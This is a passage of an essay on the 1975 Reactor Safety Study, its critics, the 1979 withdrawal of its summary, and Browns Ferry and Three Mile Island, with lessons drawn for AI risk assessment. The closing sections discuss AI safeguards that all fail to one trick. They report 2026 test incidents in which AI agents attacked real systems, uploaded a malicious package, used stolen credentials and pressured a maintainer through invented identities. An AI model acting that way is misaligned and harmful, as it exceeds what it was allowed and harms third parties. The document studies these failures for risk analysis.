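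Lewis and colleagues had no quarrel with the principle from which the team started. When nobody knows which model of a system is right, an analyst can list the candidates, calculate the failure probability P(M) under each model M, and weight it by Q(M), the analyst's degree of belief in that model:

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

This works if the list covers every possibility and the models do not overlap. The team found such a list too hard to make, so it used the two bounds and the square root instead.

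The formula also shows how strong the team's assumption was. If the two rod models are the only candidates, an analyst has to put 99.9 per cent of the weight on independent failure and 0.1 per cent on the model with a common cause to get 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic mean corresponds to equal weights. Hardly any engineer who knew that the rods shared a design and a maintenance crew would have been 99.9 per cent sure that they failed independently, but the team could publish its calculation without openly claiming such confidence.

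### Why the Review Group preferred bounds

The Group wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". It considered the lower bound absurdly low, saw no reason to think the two bounds were equally far from the truth, and found no evidence for the log-normal shape.

The absurd lower bound of 10⁻¹² distorted the answer most, because the team took a geometric mean, in which the lower bound counts as much as the upper bound of 10⁻⁶. In an arithmetic mean, the lower bound would have been negligible. If the team had chosen 10⁻⁸ as its lower bound, the answer would have been 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher, with no new evidence about control rods.

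Because the data were so few and the models so far apart, the Group thought it better to give bounds than a single number. It said the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful, which ruled out the model with independent failures. It also said analysts should try several methods of calculation to see how far the bounds move, and carry the uncertainty through every later stage to see how it affects the conclusion. Taking the square root instead hid the millionfold gap between the two rod models and kept it out of the final uncertainty band.

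Bounds are less convenient than a single number when filling in a tree, but an analyst can run the tree twice, once with each bound. The single number is unnecessary if the core melt frequency hardly changes, and the analyst should tell readers if it changes a great deal.

The Group also pointed to better evidence on whether a reactor would shut down. NRC staff had since counted 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, in which they found one failure of a complete shutdown system. It came to light during a test at an American-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany, and was probably the failure that E. P. Epler had in mind in 1969. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when the reactor needs it is

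0.0015 × 2/52 = 0.00006, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

This figure covers the whole shutdown system, so it cannot be compared directly with 10⁻⁹ for three particular rods. It was four to five times the study's own estimate for the system. One event is weak evidence. At the usual 90 per cent confidence level, it is compatible with any rate from about 0.00008 to 0.007 a year, a ninetyfold range. That range is still much narrower than the gap between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is based on an actual failure.

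The control rod calculation attracted more anger than its effect on the final result justified. Lewis and colleagues explained that most disputes about the study set one side's judgement against the other's, but critics could write this calculation on a single line and show what was wrong with it. Lewis and colleagues regretted that some of the NRC staff had defended it for so long.

Rasmussen's team used the same shortcut for earthquakes, with less harm. It estimated the chance that a moderate earthquake would knock out two safety systems at once as 10⁻⁶ if the failures were independent and 10⁻³ if one always accompanied the other. It used the geometric mean, 3 × 10⁻⁵, but gave this figure an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way. According to a note to the NRC table, assuming complete dependence would raise the frequency of earthquake-induced core melts at a plant on firm ground from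 6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Readers could therefore see that the assumption changed the result by a factor of five, whereas this kind of information had not been visible in the control-rod calculation.

### Thin data, log-normal curves and 98 other reactors

The study's team fitted a log-normal distribution to nearly every set of failure data, including some that did not look log-normal, and a few of the fitted curves had all the data points on one side. Lewis and colleagues considered this sloppy but mostly harmless. None of the fits they saw was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three, because the data kept the curve in roughly the right place. In the rod calculation, assuming a log-normal distribution could make a difference of a factor of 500, because there were no such data to constrain the curve.

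The Group was more concerned about how little data the study often had. In some cases the team derived a distribution from a handful of points, and for one set of valves it drew a curve of failure over time from a single observed failure time. The Group accepted that analysts must use whatever information exists, but they must also allow for more uncertainty when they have less data, and the study did not always do so.

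Another procedure, called smoothing, changed the estimated size of radioactive releases. The team had sorted accidents into categories by how much material would escape. Because it was unsure of the amounts, it added 10 per cent of each category's probability to the neighbouring categories. In one of the smaller-release categories for Surry, the accidents originally assigned to it had a combined probability below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Smoothing raised the category's probability to 6 × 10⁻⁶, with most of the total coming from neighbouring categories. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong", even though it made reactors look more dangerous. They added that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk.

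The study applied its results to other plants on the argument that newer reactors were safer. The Group replied that reactors differ in ways that affect their risk. At Peach Bottom, an automatic device switched off certain pumps if the control rods failed to go in after an upset, which reduced the calculated probability of a meltdown in that situation by a factor of ten. Many other boiling-water reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. The team had allowed for differences in local weather and population but had not widened the uncertainty band to cover differences between reactors.

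Some readers also mistook the study's medians for means. The median is the value with equal chances of being too high and too low. In a log-normal distribution the mean is higher, because a few very large values pull it up, so these readers thought the study was predicting fewer failures than it was. The Group thought the study had explained this poorly.

Lewis and colleagues were more generous than many critics about the study's use of expert judgement. The team had used engineers' subjective probabilities for individual steps, though never for a core melt as a whole, and the Group thought this necessary and reasonable. They compared it to horse racing, where the final betting odds closely match the results over many races. The comparison works only for people who have watched many similar events. Nobody had seen the steel vessel around a large reactor core burst, for example, and the Group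 wanted extra caution wherever a result depended on such a guess. The NRC report checked how much the vessel estimate mattered, and found that the team's figure of one burst in 10 million vessel-years would have to be about 100 times too low before it affected the core melt frequency at Surry.

The Group's broader complaint was that the Reactor Safety Study often failed to label which numbers came from measurements, which from models and which from somebody's opinion. Adding those labels would have taken little work, and it would have let readers find calculations like the control-rod one themselves.

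### Whether the result was too high or too low

After a year of work, Lewis and colleagues could not decide whether the study's core melt frequency was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and could not tell which were larger. The study probably understated the risk from common-cause failures and may have missed some accident sequences. But it also made little allowance for operators improvising in an emergency, and many uncertain inputs reflected the regulators' habit of assuming the worse value.

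The Group was sure that the uncertainty band, a factor of five, was too narrow, but it had no time to calculate a better one. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could apply the method to something as complicated as a reactor well enough to be confident that core melts were much rarer than the accident record alone could prove.

The electricity industry was more definite about how far off the study's numbers might be. Its research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had commissioned its own reviews of the study and then published a comparison of those reviews with the Group's. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* reported broad agreement with the Group, except on failures to shut down and on the direction of the overall error. It concluded that the results could be too optimistic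 by a factor of four at most and were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. Applied roughly to the headline figure, these factors give a most likely core melt frequency of one in 240,000 per reactor-year and a worst case of one in 5,000.

This finding calls for caution because the utilities that paid for the work owned the reactors, and Science Applications had worked on the original study. The comparison also found the study's uncertainty band too narrow by a factor of 13. That is consistent with the study understating risk by at most a factor of four only if nearly all of the extra uncertainty is toward lower risk, which is a strong claim given that the Group had found important errors in both directions. But the industry's reviewers and the Group agreed that the original band was much too narrow, and the industry had no obvious reason to exaggerate that.

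Robert Budnitz, a member of the Group, said in a 2015 lecture that the study's "frequencies are more or less right," as Bartel records. He thought the team had made its worst mistakes where it lacked data or experiments. A German study of the Biblis plant had reached similar results, but it used similar techniques and so could have repeated some of the same errors.

### What the study achieved

The most useful results did not depend on the exact core melt frequency. Regulators had long designed their rules around the rupture of a very large pipe. The team found that at Surry such ruptures led to about 3 core melts per million reactor-years, while leaks through holes between half an inch and two inches across led to about 20. Small leaks were ten times as likely to start, and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. At Peach Bottom, ordinary upsets that required a shutdown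 mattered far more than leaks of any size. Human error was important throughout. In 1978 the Group complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not adequately reflect these findings. A few months later, a small leak and a series of human errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The team also found a defect at Surry. Two valves in a row separated the high-pressure cooling circuit from low-pressure pipes that ran outside the containment building. If both valves failed, the pipes would burst and radioactive material would bypass the containment. One of the valves could stick open without anybody noticing, which left the plant dependent on the other. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. It made up a small share of core melts but dominated the large releases. Testing the valves monthly would make it about 20 times rarer. The problem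 had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978, and the repair would have been worth making even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of ten.

These successes help explain why Lewis and colleagues rejected so many of the study's numbers but still recommended its method. They considered the study the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. Where data were too thin to estimate a probability reliably, they wanted analysts to keep using the trees to learn how accidents develop, and to state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to quantify everything.

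### The same problem with AI safeguards

The control-rod problem will arise in an AI study as soon as analysts multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past the model's training to refuse, a filter on incoming messages and a monitor on outgoing ones, and each misses one attempt in 100. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million succeeds. If one in ten of each safeguard's misses comes from a trick that defeats all three, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. With 100,000 attempts a year, the first assumption gives one success every ten years and the second gives about 100 a year. The geometric mean of the two rates is about 3 successes a year, and the arithmetic mean is about 50.

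Measuring each safeguard more carefully would not settle the matter, because when data are missing, a modelling choice can change the answer more than any likely improvement in measurement. If the true miss rate were 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the geometric mean would rise by less than half, whereas the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of 16. Likewise, in the reactor calculation, the failure rate of a single rod would have to be wrong by a factor of about 22 to change the result as much as the choice between the two means did.

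Unlike Rasmussen's team, an AI institute can attack all the safeguards together thousands of times and count how often they fail at once. This replaces the assumption about dependence with data for the kinds of attack that testers know. For attacks that nobody has tried yet, the institute should publish both bounds, explain which assumption separates them, and show how much the final estimate changes between them.

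## The 1979 withdrawal of the executive summary

The Reactor Safety Study was nearly a foot thick, and most of the officials and members of the public who read any of it read only the twelve-page executive summary. Rasmussen's team began the summary by calling the risks to the public "comparatively small". They wrote that other accidents and natural disasters, such as fires, air crashes and earthquakes, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people and about 1,000 times more likely to cause comparably large property damage. A table in the NRC summary listed the average American's yearly chance of dying as one in 4,000 from motor vehicles, one in 30,000 from drowning, one in 2 million from lightning and, with 100 plants running, one in 5 billion from reactor accidents.

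The NRC repeated these figures in its press release of October 1975 and described the risk as "very low" compared with other natural and man-made risks. Its chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". Joseph Hendrie (1979), a later chairman, reproduced passages from the release in papers he sent to Congress. They show that Rasmussen's team had compared accidents that kill large numbers of people, but the NRC claimed more broadly that nuclear plants were 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents".

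### What the comparisons left out

The summary's headline comparison of deaths left out delayed deaths, contaminated land and uncertainty. The summary mentioned these mostly in footnotes and in a question-and-answer section after the graphs.

The executive summary's comparison of reactor accidents with other disasters counted only people who would die within about a year. A footnote explained that nobody had figures for the delayed deaths caused by fires or dam failures, so the team could compare only early deaths. That is a fair reason, but leaving out delayed deaths favoured reactors, because radiation does much of its harm through cancers that appear decades later. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the summary's own figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 additional cancers a year among 10 million exposed people, or about 5,000 in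 total if that rate lasted for thirty years. The NRC's press release dealt with these cancers by pointing out that they would be hard to detect. This was true, since they would add only 1 per cent to the 17,000 cases a year that the team expected in such a population anyway, but there could still be thousands of them.

The graph of property damage included the cost of moving people and cleaning up, so the opening pages showed land contamination only as a sum of money. Later pages gave the areas. The largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles, and a few hundred to a few thousand square miles might need decontamination. An accident that emptied 20 square miles had a probability of one in 100,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that is once in a thousand years, far more often than the accidents that dominated the graphs of deaths.

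In notes under the graphs, the team put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way for the probabilities and a factor of four for the number of deaths, but the figure of one in 5 billion had no range next to it. That figure was an average over the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site, and it implies one early death among them about every 330 years. Few readers could have worked out from this average that the risk consisted of a very small chance of thousands of deaths.

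Reviewers of the 1974 draft had pointed out some of these problems. Several asked the team to label the deaths "early fatalities". Others wanted the curves for other hazards to show where recorded experience ended and extrapolation began. The team did neither. Lewis and colleagues called its failure to respond to the first request "egregious".

People remembered the summary's comparison with meteors. It put the probability of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer explained the study and applied that probability to any "serious nuclear accident". But the summary also put the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country at one in 200 per year, which is 5,000 times as high. Lehrer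 was a careful journalist, but he was working from a reassuring document and missed the distinction between a core melt and 1,000 immediate deaths.

### Udall's complaint and the Review Group

Congressman Morris Udall of Arizona chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC. He held hearings on the study in June 1976, and his staff published a critical report in January 1977. That March he asked the NRC to convene a group, including critics of the study, to write a new summary. Udall later told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he had been troubled to see the study used to support the Price-Anderson limits on the industry's liability.

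The NRC refused to commission a new summary. Its chairman, Marcus Rowden, replied in April that Rasmussen's team had written the existing one and that it would still represent their views whatever anyone else wrote. He offered an independent review of the study and the comments on it. Udall disagreed, complaining of a "misleading impression concerning the certainty and comprehensiveness" of the conclusions. He accepted the offer, but on condition that the reviewers said clearly what the study did and did not show. Harold Lewis, the physicist who had agreed to lead the review, also thought the summary was defective, but he told Udall that rewriting it would be a "futile gesture" and that his group could do more good by examining the study itself.

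The Review Group had seven members:

| Member | Position in 1977 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis (chair) | University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired a 1975 reactor safety study for the American Physical Society |
| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Member of the 1975 physicists' study |
| Frank von Hippel | Princeton University | Member of the 1975 physicists' study and a public critic of Rasmussen's work |
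| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Former head of safety research at the AEC and then the NRC |
| Walter Loewenstein | Electric Power Research Institute | Safety director at the utilities' research body |
| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency | Radiation regulator |
| Fredrik Zachariasen | California Institute of Technology | Physicist |

The NRC wanted the Group to include critics of the study, defenders of it and people who had taken no position. The Group was less balanced in skills than in opinion. It admitted that none of its members specialized in human error, which it considered central to the risk.

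The way the NRC chose them is harder to defend. Saul Levine, who had managed the Reactor Safety Study day to day, was by then the NRC's director of research. With the commissioners' approval, he recruited Lewis, and they redrafted the charter and proposed the members. In 1978, while the Group was still at work, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on the Group. He told Hendrie that Budnitz was honourable, that other members also had connections, and that he himself did not believe in surrendering to "people with suspicious minds".

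Lewis also wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the Group, and the Group's report was harsh enough to make this believable. If the Group had praised the study, critics could have dismissed its work by pointing to Levine's part in selecting the members. Members could also dissent in print, which was a useful safeguard. Von Hippel, for example, dissociated himself from a section that rejected an accusation of dishonesty against Rasmussen's team.

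### A public statement presented as a summary

The Group thought a study could have a main report for serious readers, appendices for specialists, and an executive summary that gave the main findings to decision-makers with little time. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's team had written its summary for the public, in a "generally soothing tone", and that the summary described the study's contents poorly. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the report.

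The Group thought the NRC should have put the comparisons in a separate document, though it conceded that even this was debatable. One reason was that cars, air travel and hurricanes differ from nuclear power in both their risks and their benefits. Another was that people do not treat equal probabilities equally. The Group quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes on an old argument that a chance of one in 10,000 is negligible, because a healthy man of 56 ignores the same chance of dying within a day. The historian Edward Gibbon had replied by asking whether anyone would feel perfectly easy with his name on one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose someone to die immediately.

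Rasmussen's team had written that it did not judge whether the risk was acceptable. But readers could easily infer a judgement from a table that ranked the risk from reactors far below that from lightning, and two chapters of the main report contained similar comparisons. The Group found that these comparisons had also damaged the technical review. Few outsiders could check the calculations, and some of their limited effort went into arguing about whether society should accept nuclear power.

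### The statement of 18 January 1979

The Group reported in September 1978, and the NRC answered four months later with a policy statement, which Hendrie sent to Udall and the chairmen of two other congressional committees. The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said they did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

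The commissioners did not reject the whole study. They let staff keep using the parts where the data and methods were good enough, and they supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in regulation. They also set rules for how staff could use the numbers.

The commissioners also told staff to send the Group's report and the policy statement to everyone known to have received the study, in the United States and abroad. Staff could distribute the study or its summary in future only with both documents attached. This was a sensible way to correct a printed report, because new readers would get the criticism along with the claims. But the summary had already been circulating for more than three years, and the correction could not reach the much larger number of people who knew the study only from news reports.

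The NRC had already asked its staff how much they had relied on the study. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the Lewis who chaired the Group, sent the results to a licensing appeal board. The staff had found many documents that mentioned the study but only three uses that they thought needed reconsidering: in the licensing requirements for a proposed reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, in a numerical safety target for failures to shut down, and in an assurance that the backup direct-current power supplies were adequate. The staff also found that most NRC correspondence about the study had not explained its uncertainties properly, and at least one staff member argued that relying on the study had led to faulty decisions. The staff were judging their own work, but if the survey was roughly right, the summary had influenced what the NRC told Congress and the public more than it had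 influenced individual licensing decisions.

### How the press, the industry and the staff reacted

Robert MacNeil opened the television programme by saying the government had admitted that some of the reassurance it had been "peddling" was unfounded. He asked Lewis whether this meant nuclear power was less safe than people had thought. Lewis said no, and answered that it meant "that we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were".

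The other guests drew conclusions that better suited their own positions. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, expected bad publicity but said that the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement, since it planned to use the techniques more effectively. The text supported him on the method, but he passed over the sentence in which the commissioners called the overall risk estimate unreliable. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of reactor safety, said that the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had "essentially been demolished", and he wanted the NRC to re-examine every operating plant. He was right about the estimate, and he conceded that nobody could prove reactors unsafe either. Udall was pleased, and said that the NRC was beginning to act as the impartial referee that Congress had wanted when it broke up the AEC.

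NRC staff seem to have paid more attention to the withdrawal than to the support for the method, although the commissioners had asked for more of this work in the same statement. An agency is unlikely to rush back to a technique that has just embarrassed it in public. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen in 1972 and later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled a "chilling effect on the staff". The NRC's historian writes that PRA was dead for two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island revived interest in it.

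### Summarising an AI risk study

The nearest AI counterpart to such a document is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition came out in February 2026 with a short executive summary and a longer summary for policymakers. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's process makes it harder for a minister to change the text as Commissioner Ramey did in 1973, when he added the comparison with everyday hazards to Rasmussen's study. The report does not estimate an overall probability of catastrophe, so the main danger in shortening it is losing the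 caveats that evidence is weak or experts disagree. A government study that did estimate a probability would be harder to summarize, as the NRC's was in 1975.

Having the same people write the study and its summary helps, because they know the caveats, but it would not have prevented the trouble in 1975. According to Rowden, Rasmussen's team wrote the summary themselves, though the comparisons in it originated with Ramey. The commissioning body should therefore also have outside reviewers check every sentence of the summary against the main report before publication, and publish any objections the authors reject.

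Every probability in the summary needs its range in the same sentence, especially for AI, where the ranges are likely to be wider than for reactors. Suppose the analysts' uncertainty is log-normal and they are 90 per cent sure that the true frequency lies within a factor of five of their median. The mean is then about 1.6 times the median, so a reader who sees only the median is not badly misled. If the range is a factor of 100 either way, the mean is about 50 times the median, and a minister who multiplied the median by the expected damage to decide how much to spend on prevention would spend far too little.

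The summary should also state which harm each number describes. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might kill a few people at once and many more over the following weeks, as hospitals and heating failed. A summary that counted only the immediate deaths would repeat the mistake of 1975, even with an accurate footnote.

The summary of an AI risk study should not compare AI with dissimilar risks. This will be difficult in Britain, because the National Risk Register exists to compare different emergencies, and ministers will reasonably want to know whether AI deserves more attention than floods. They can make that comparison in the register, provided it shows that the flood estimate comes from long records and the AI estimate mostly from models and judgement. If the comparison appears in the study, its authors will have to defend a view about which risks are acceptable when they should be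 defending their calculations.

The agency's own view belongs in a separate policy statement, signed by the officials responsible for it, so that readers can tell which claims come from the analysts and which from the government. The NRC praised the study so warmly in its 1975 press release that it later had to withdraw the endorsement, which it hadn't needed to give.

An institute that finds a serious error can attach the correction to the online copy within hours and send it to everyone who received the original. It should state just as prominently which findings and methods it still supports. Otherwise its staff may avoid the whole subject, as the NRC's staff did.

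## Browns Ferry, Three Mile Island and the scenarios a study leaves out

A fault tree's total will be wrong if the analysts left out an important way for the reactor to fail, even if every number on the tree is right. Two accidents tested the Reactor Safety Study's list of scenarios. A fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, between the study's draft and final versions, and Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown in March 1979.

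### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry set fire to sealing foam while using a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The fire spread along the cables and disabled many of the reactor's safety systems. Lewis and colleagues called it the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor up to 1978.

After a shutdown, a reactor core still gives off heat and boils away water, which the operators have to replace. At Browns Ferry they also had to keep the pressure low by opening relief valves. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire. When the last four failed after 5½ hours, the only pump that could still supply water was a small one meant for driving the control rods. It could not have kept up for long. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

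The fire was a common-cause failure because it disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up. Regulators had foreseen that a fire in one cable tray could do this, so their rules required the cables of backup systems to run separately, but Browns Ferry broke those rules.

The finished study did not present fire as an important cause of accidents, partly because of its method. An event tree allows only for success or failure at each step, whereas fires differ in size and in how soon somebody puts them out. The Group thought analysts would have to extend the method to handle fires.

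Rasmussen's team first dropped the accident sequences that seemed too unlikely, then looked for common causes only in the rest. It could therefore miss a sequence that seemed negligible but that a fire can make likely by disabling several systems at once.

Trees also tend to describe a plant as its designers drew it. The Group gave the example of a DC-10 airliner whose baggage door failed. The structure between the cabin and the baggage compartment buckled, and the hydraulic lines ran along that structure. Failure rates for doors and hydraulic lines would not have revealed this connection. A Boeing 747 that hit the runway lights at San Francisco lost most of its hydraulic systems but could still land, because its lines were far enough apart for one system to survive.

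### A 63 per cent chance that meant nothing

Rasmussen's team analysed the fire afterwards in an appendix, and put the chance that it would have led to a core melt at one in 300. The team wanted to know how likely the last four valves had been to fail sooner, when the core was hotter and the water was boiling away faster. It assumed that they failed at random, at a constant rate. If the average time to failure is *T*, the chance of failure before time *t* is then

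1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

The team had one observation, 5½ hours, and used it as the average. The chance that the valves would fail before 5½ hours was therefore 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent.

The team would have got 63 per cent for any valves, whether they lasted ten minutes or a week, because *t* and *T* are the same number. These valves worked by compressed air from a shared tank, and failed because they had operated so often that the tank ran out. An analyst who knew this would have asked how much air the tank held and how much each operation used.

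The Group compared the calculation to predicting how far a car will go on a tank of petrol. If a car has just gone 250 miles on a full tank, the same formula gives it a chance of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of going 500 miles on the next one.

The Group would not say whether one in 300 was better or worse than other people's estimates. It also distrusted the phrase "near miss". A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because it could as easily have landed somewhere else, but a car that passes five feet away in the opposite lane usually isn't, because its driver is steering it. Judging how close Browns Ferry came to a meltdown requires knowing which events in the fire depended on chance, and the Group found few.

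But fire's share of the risk depends heavily on that estimate. American utilities had run large commercial reactors for about 300 reactor-years by 1978. One such fire in 300 reactor-years, with a one in 300 chance of a melt, gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ melts per reactor-year, roughly a fifth of the study's total of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the chance of a melt was really one in 30, fires alone would cause more than twice as many melts as all the accidents in the study combined. The Group counted an omission as significant if it at least doubled the overall risk, so leaving out fire would be significant if the chance of a melt was above about one in 67.

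The fire could also have been a fluke. When a great many rare events are possible, some are bound to happen, just as somebody is occasionally dealt all thirteen spades in an honest game of bridge. The Group did not know enough to say whether the fire was such a case. It thought people had spent too much effort arguing about blame and near misses, and wanted an impartial body to use the fire to improve estimates of common-cause failure, human behaviour and construction quality.

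### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained out. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

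Rasmussen's team had named ordinary upsets, small leaks and human error as main contributors to the risk, and all of them played a part at Three Mile Island. The NRC historian writes that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". It also confirmed the Group's complaint that the NRC was neglecting these causes. Unlike Browns Ferry, which had exposed a gap in the team's list, Three Mile Island was a kind of accident already on it, and regulators had not done enough about it.

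The Three Mile Island accident supports the study's ranking of causes. It also fits the finding that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, since the containment held back nearly all the radioactive material.

Three Mile Island fits the study's core melt frequency less well. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in the first 300 or so reactor-years is only 1.5 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, one in 4,000, the chance is still only about 7 per cent. One accident is weak evidence, and the core melted only partly, whereas the study generally assumed a complete melt. The reactor also came from a different manufacturer than the one at Surry. Still, anybody who had taken the central estimate literally should have raised it after the accident.

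The accident at Three Mile Island doesn't show that the study's list was complete either, because an accident that was on the list is no evidence about what was missing from it. It also complicated a judgement by Lewis and colleagues, who had thought the study quite likely underrated how much operators could help in an emergency. The staff at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor by improvising, but the operators at Three Mile Island turned a small leak into a meltdown. The Group had warned that people could make an accident much better or much worse, and that both effects were hard to put into a tree.

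### Why no list is complete

A real reactor has perhaps billions of possible sequences of successes and failures, and analysts can study only a few. Lewis and colleagues therefore considered it impossible to be complete in the mathematical sense. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the omitted sequences added little to the risk, and wrote that any such calculation would always be open to revision and doubt.

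They disagreed about how much the Reactor Safety Study had missed. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up, and some argued from the operating record that the gap could not be very large. If a kind of accident the study had missed was common enough to matter, reactors should already have had precursors, events that go part of the way to an accident and stop. They knew of only one possible case, Browns Ferry, and concluded that the missing accident sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten or more.

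This argument works for accidents that need many things to go wrong, but much less well for common causes. Suppose the missing accidents were ten times as frequent as the study's total, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. If one precursor in 100 ended in a melt, 300 reactor-years would have produced about 15 precursors, and somebody would have noticed. If one in three did, the expected number of precursors would be 0.45, with a 64 per cent chance of seeing none. A common cause is more likely to resemble the second case, because it removes several safeguards at once, without a run of smaller failures for operators to learn from.

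The Group's main remedy was to defend against the causes themselves. It named eight:

- fire;
- earthquakes;
- acts of violence;
- explosions and flying debris;
- massive electrical failure;
- human error;
- floods and tsunamis;
- tornadoes and hurricanes.

A list like this is much easier to make than a list of every sequence a fire might set off. If the cables are properly separated, a fire in one tray leaves the backup system working, whatever the burned cables controlled. Analysts then need only an upper bound on the remaining risk, though they may disagree about that bound. Rasmussen's team had concluded that earthquakes contributed little, but the Group cited work by Hsieh and Okrent, who allowed for mistakes in design and construction and concluded that earthquakes might contribute a good deal.

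The Group approved of the team's decision to leave sabotage out of the calculation, because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, or even put a bound on it. But the team cited analyses which found that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. This put a limit on the damage without requiring anyone to guess how often saboteurs would try.

### Searching for AI hazards by category

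A study of AI risk cannot leave out deliberate attacks in the same way, because they are much of what worries governments. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on people who use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI systems.

A tree with fixed branches does not show how attackers adapt. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack, 40 of them by a route that developers then close. If 30 of those 40 switch to another route, attempts fall by 10 a year. An analyst who only deleted the closed branch would report a fall of 40.

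An AI system may also find routes for itself. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their framework, called PRA for AI, tries to make the search for hazards more systematic. Assessors work through four categories:

| Category | What assessors consider | Example |
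|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Finding flaws in software |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about a subject | How a payment network works |
| Affordances | What its tools and surroundings allow it to do | Access to the open internet |
| Impact domains | Which parts of society it could affect | Banking |

For each entry, assessors ask what could go wrong because the system is good at something and what could go wrong because it is bad at it. They also look at how entries combine and which ones a harmful chain of events requires. Then they trace chains forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to what would make it possible. They place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as a power of ten, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

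For example, a system with internet access that is good at hacking could attack a real server when its task was to attack a simulated one, and one that is bad at judging its surroundings could do the same by mistake. An assessor who started from a list of well-known disaster stories might miss both possibilities.

The categories make it harder to overlook a whole area of risk, but the assessor still has to imagine the right event within each one. General Electric's staff at Hanford could not do this in the 1950s. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for risks that nobody can foresee.

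A total summed from scenarios is therefore a lower bound, since every missing scenario would add to it, but only if the listed frequencies are right and the scenarios do not overlap. In the Reactor Safety Study, pessimistic assumptions may have raised the total by more than the omissions lowered it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries. Adding up estimates for all of them would count some harms twice.

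### The 2026 incidents as precursors

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

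In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents that month. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same partner. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials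 from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

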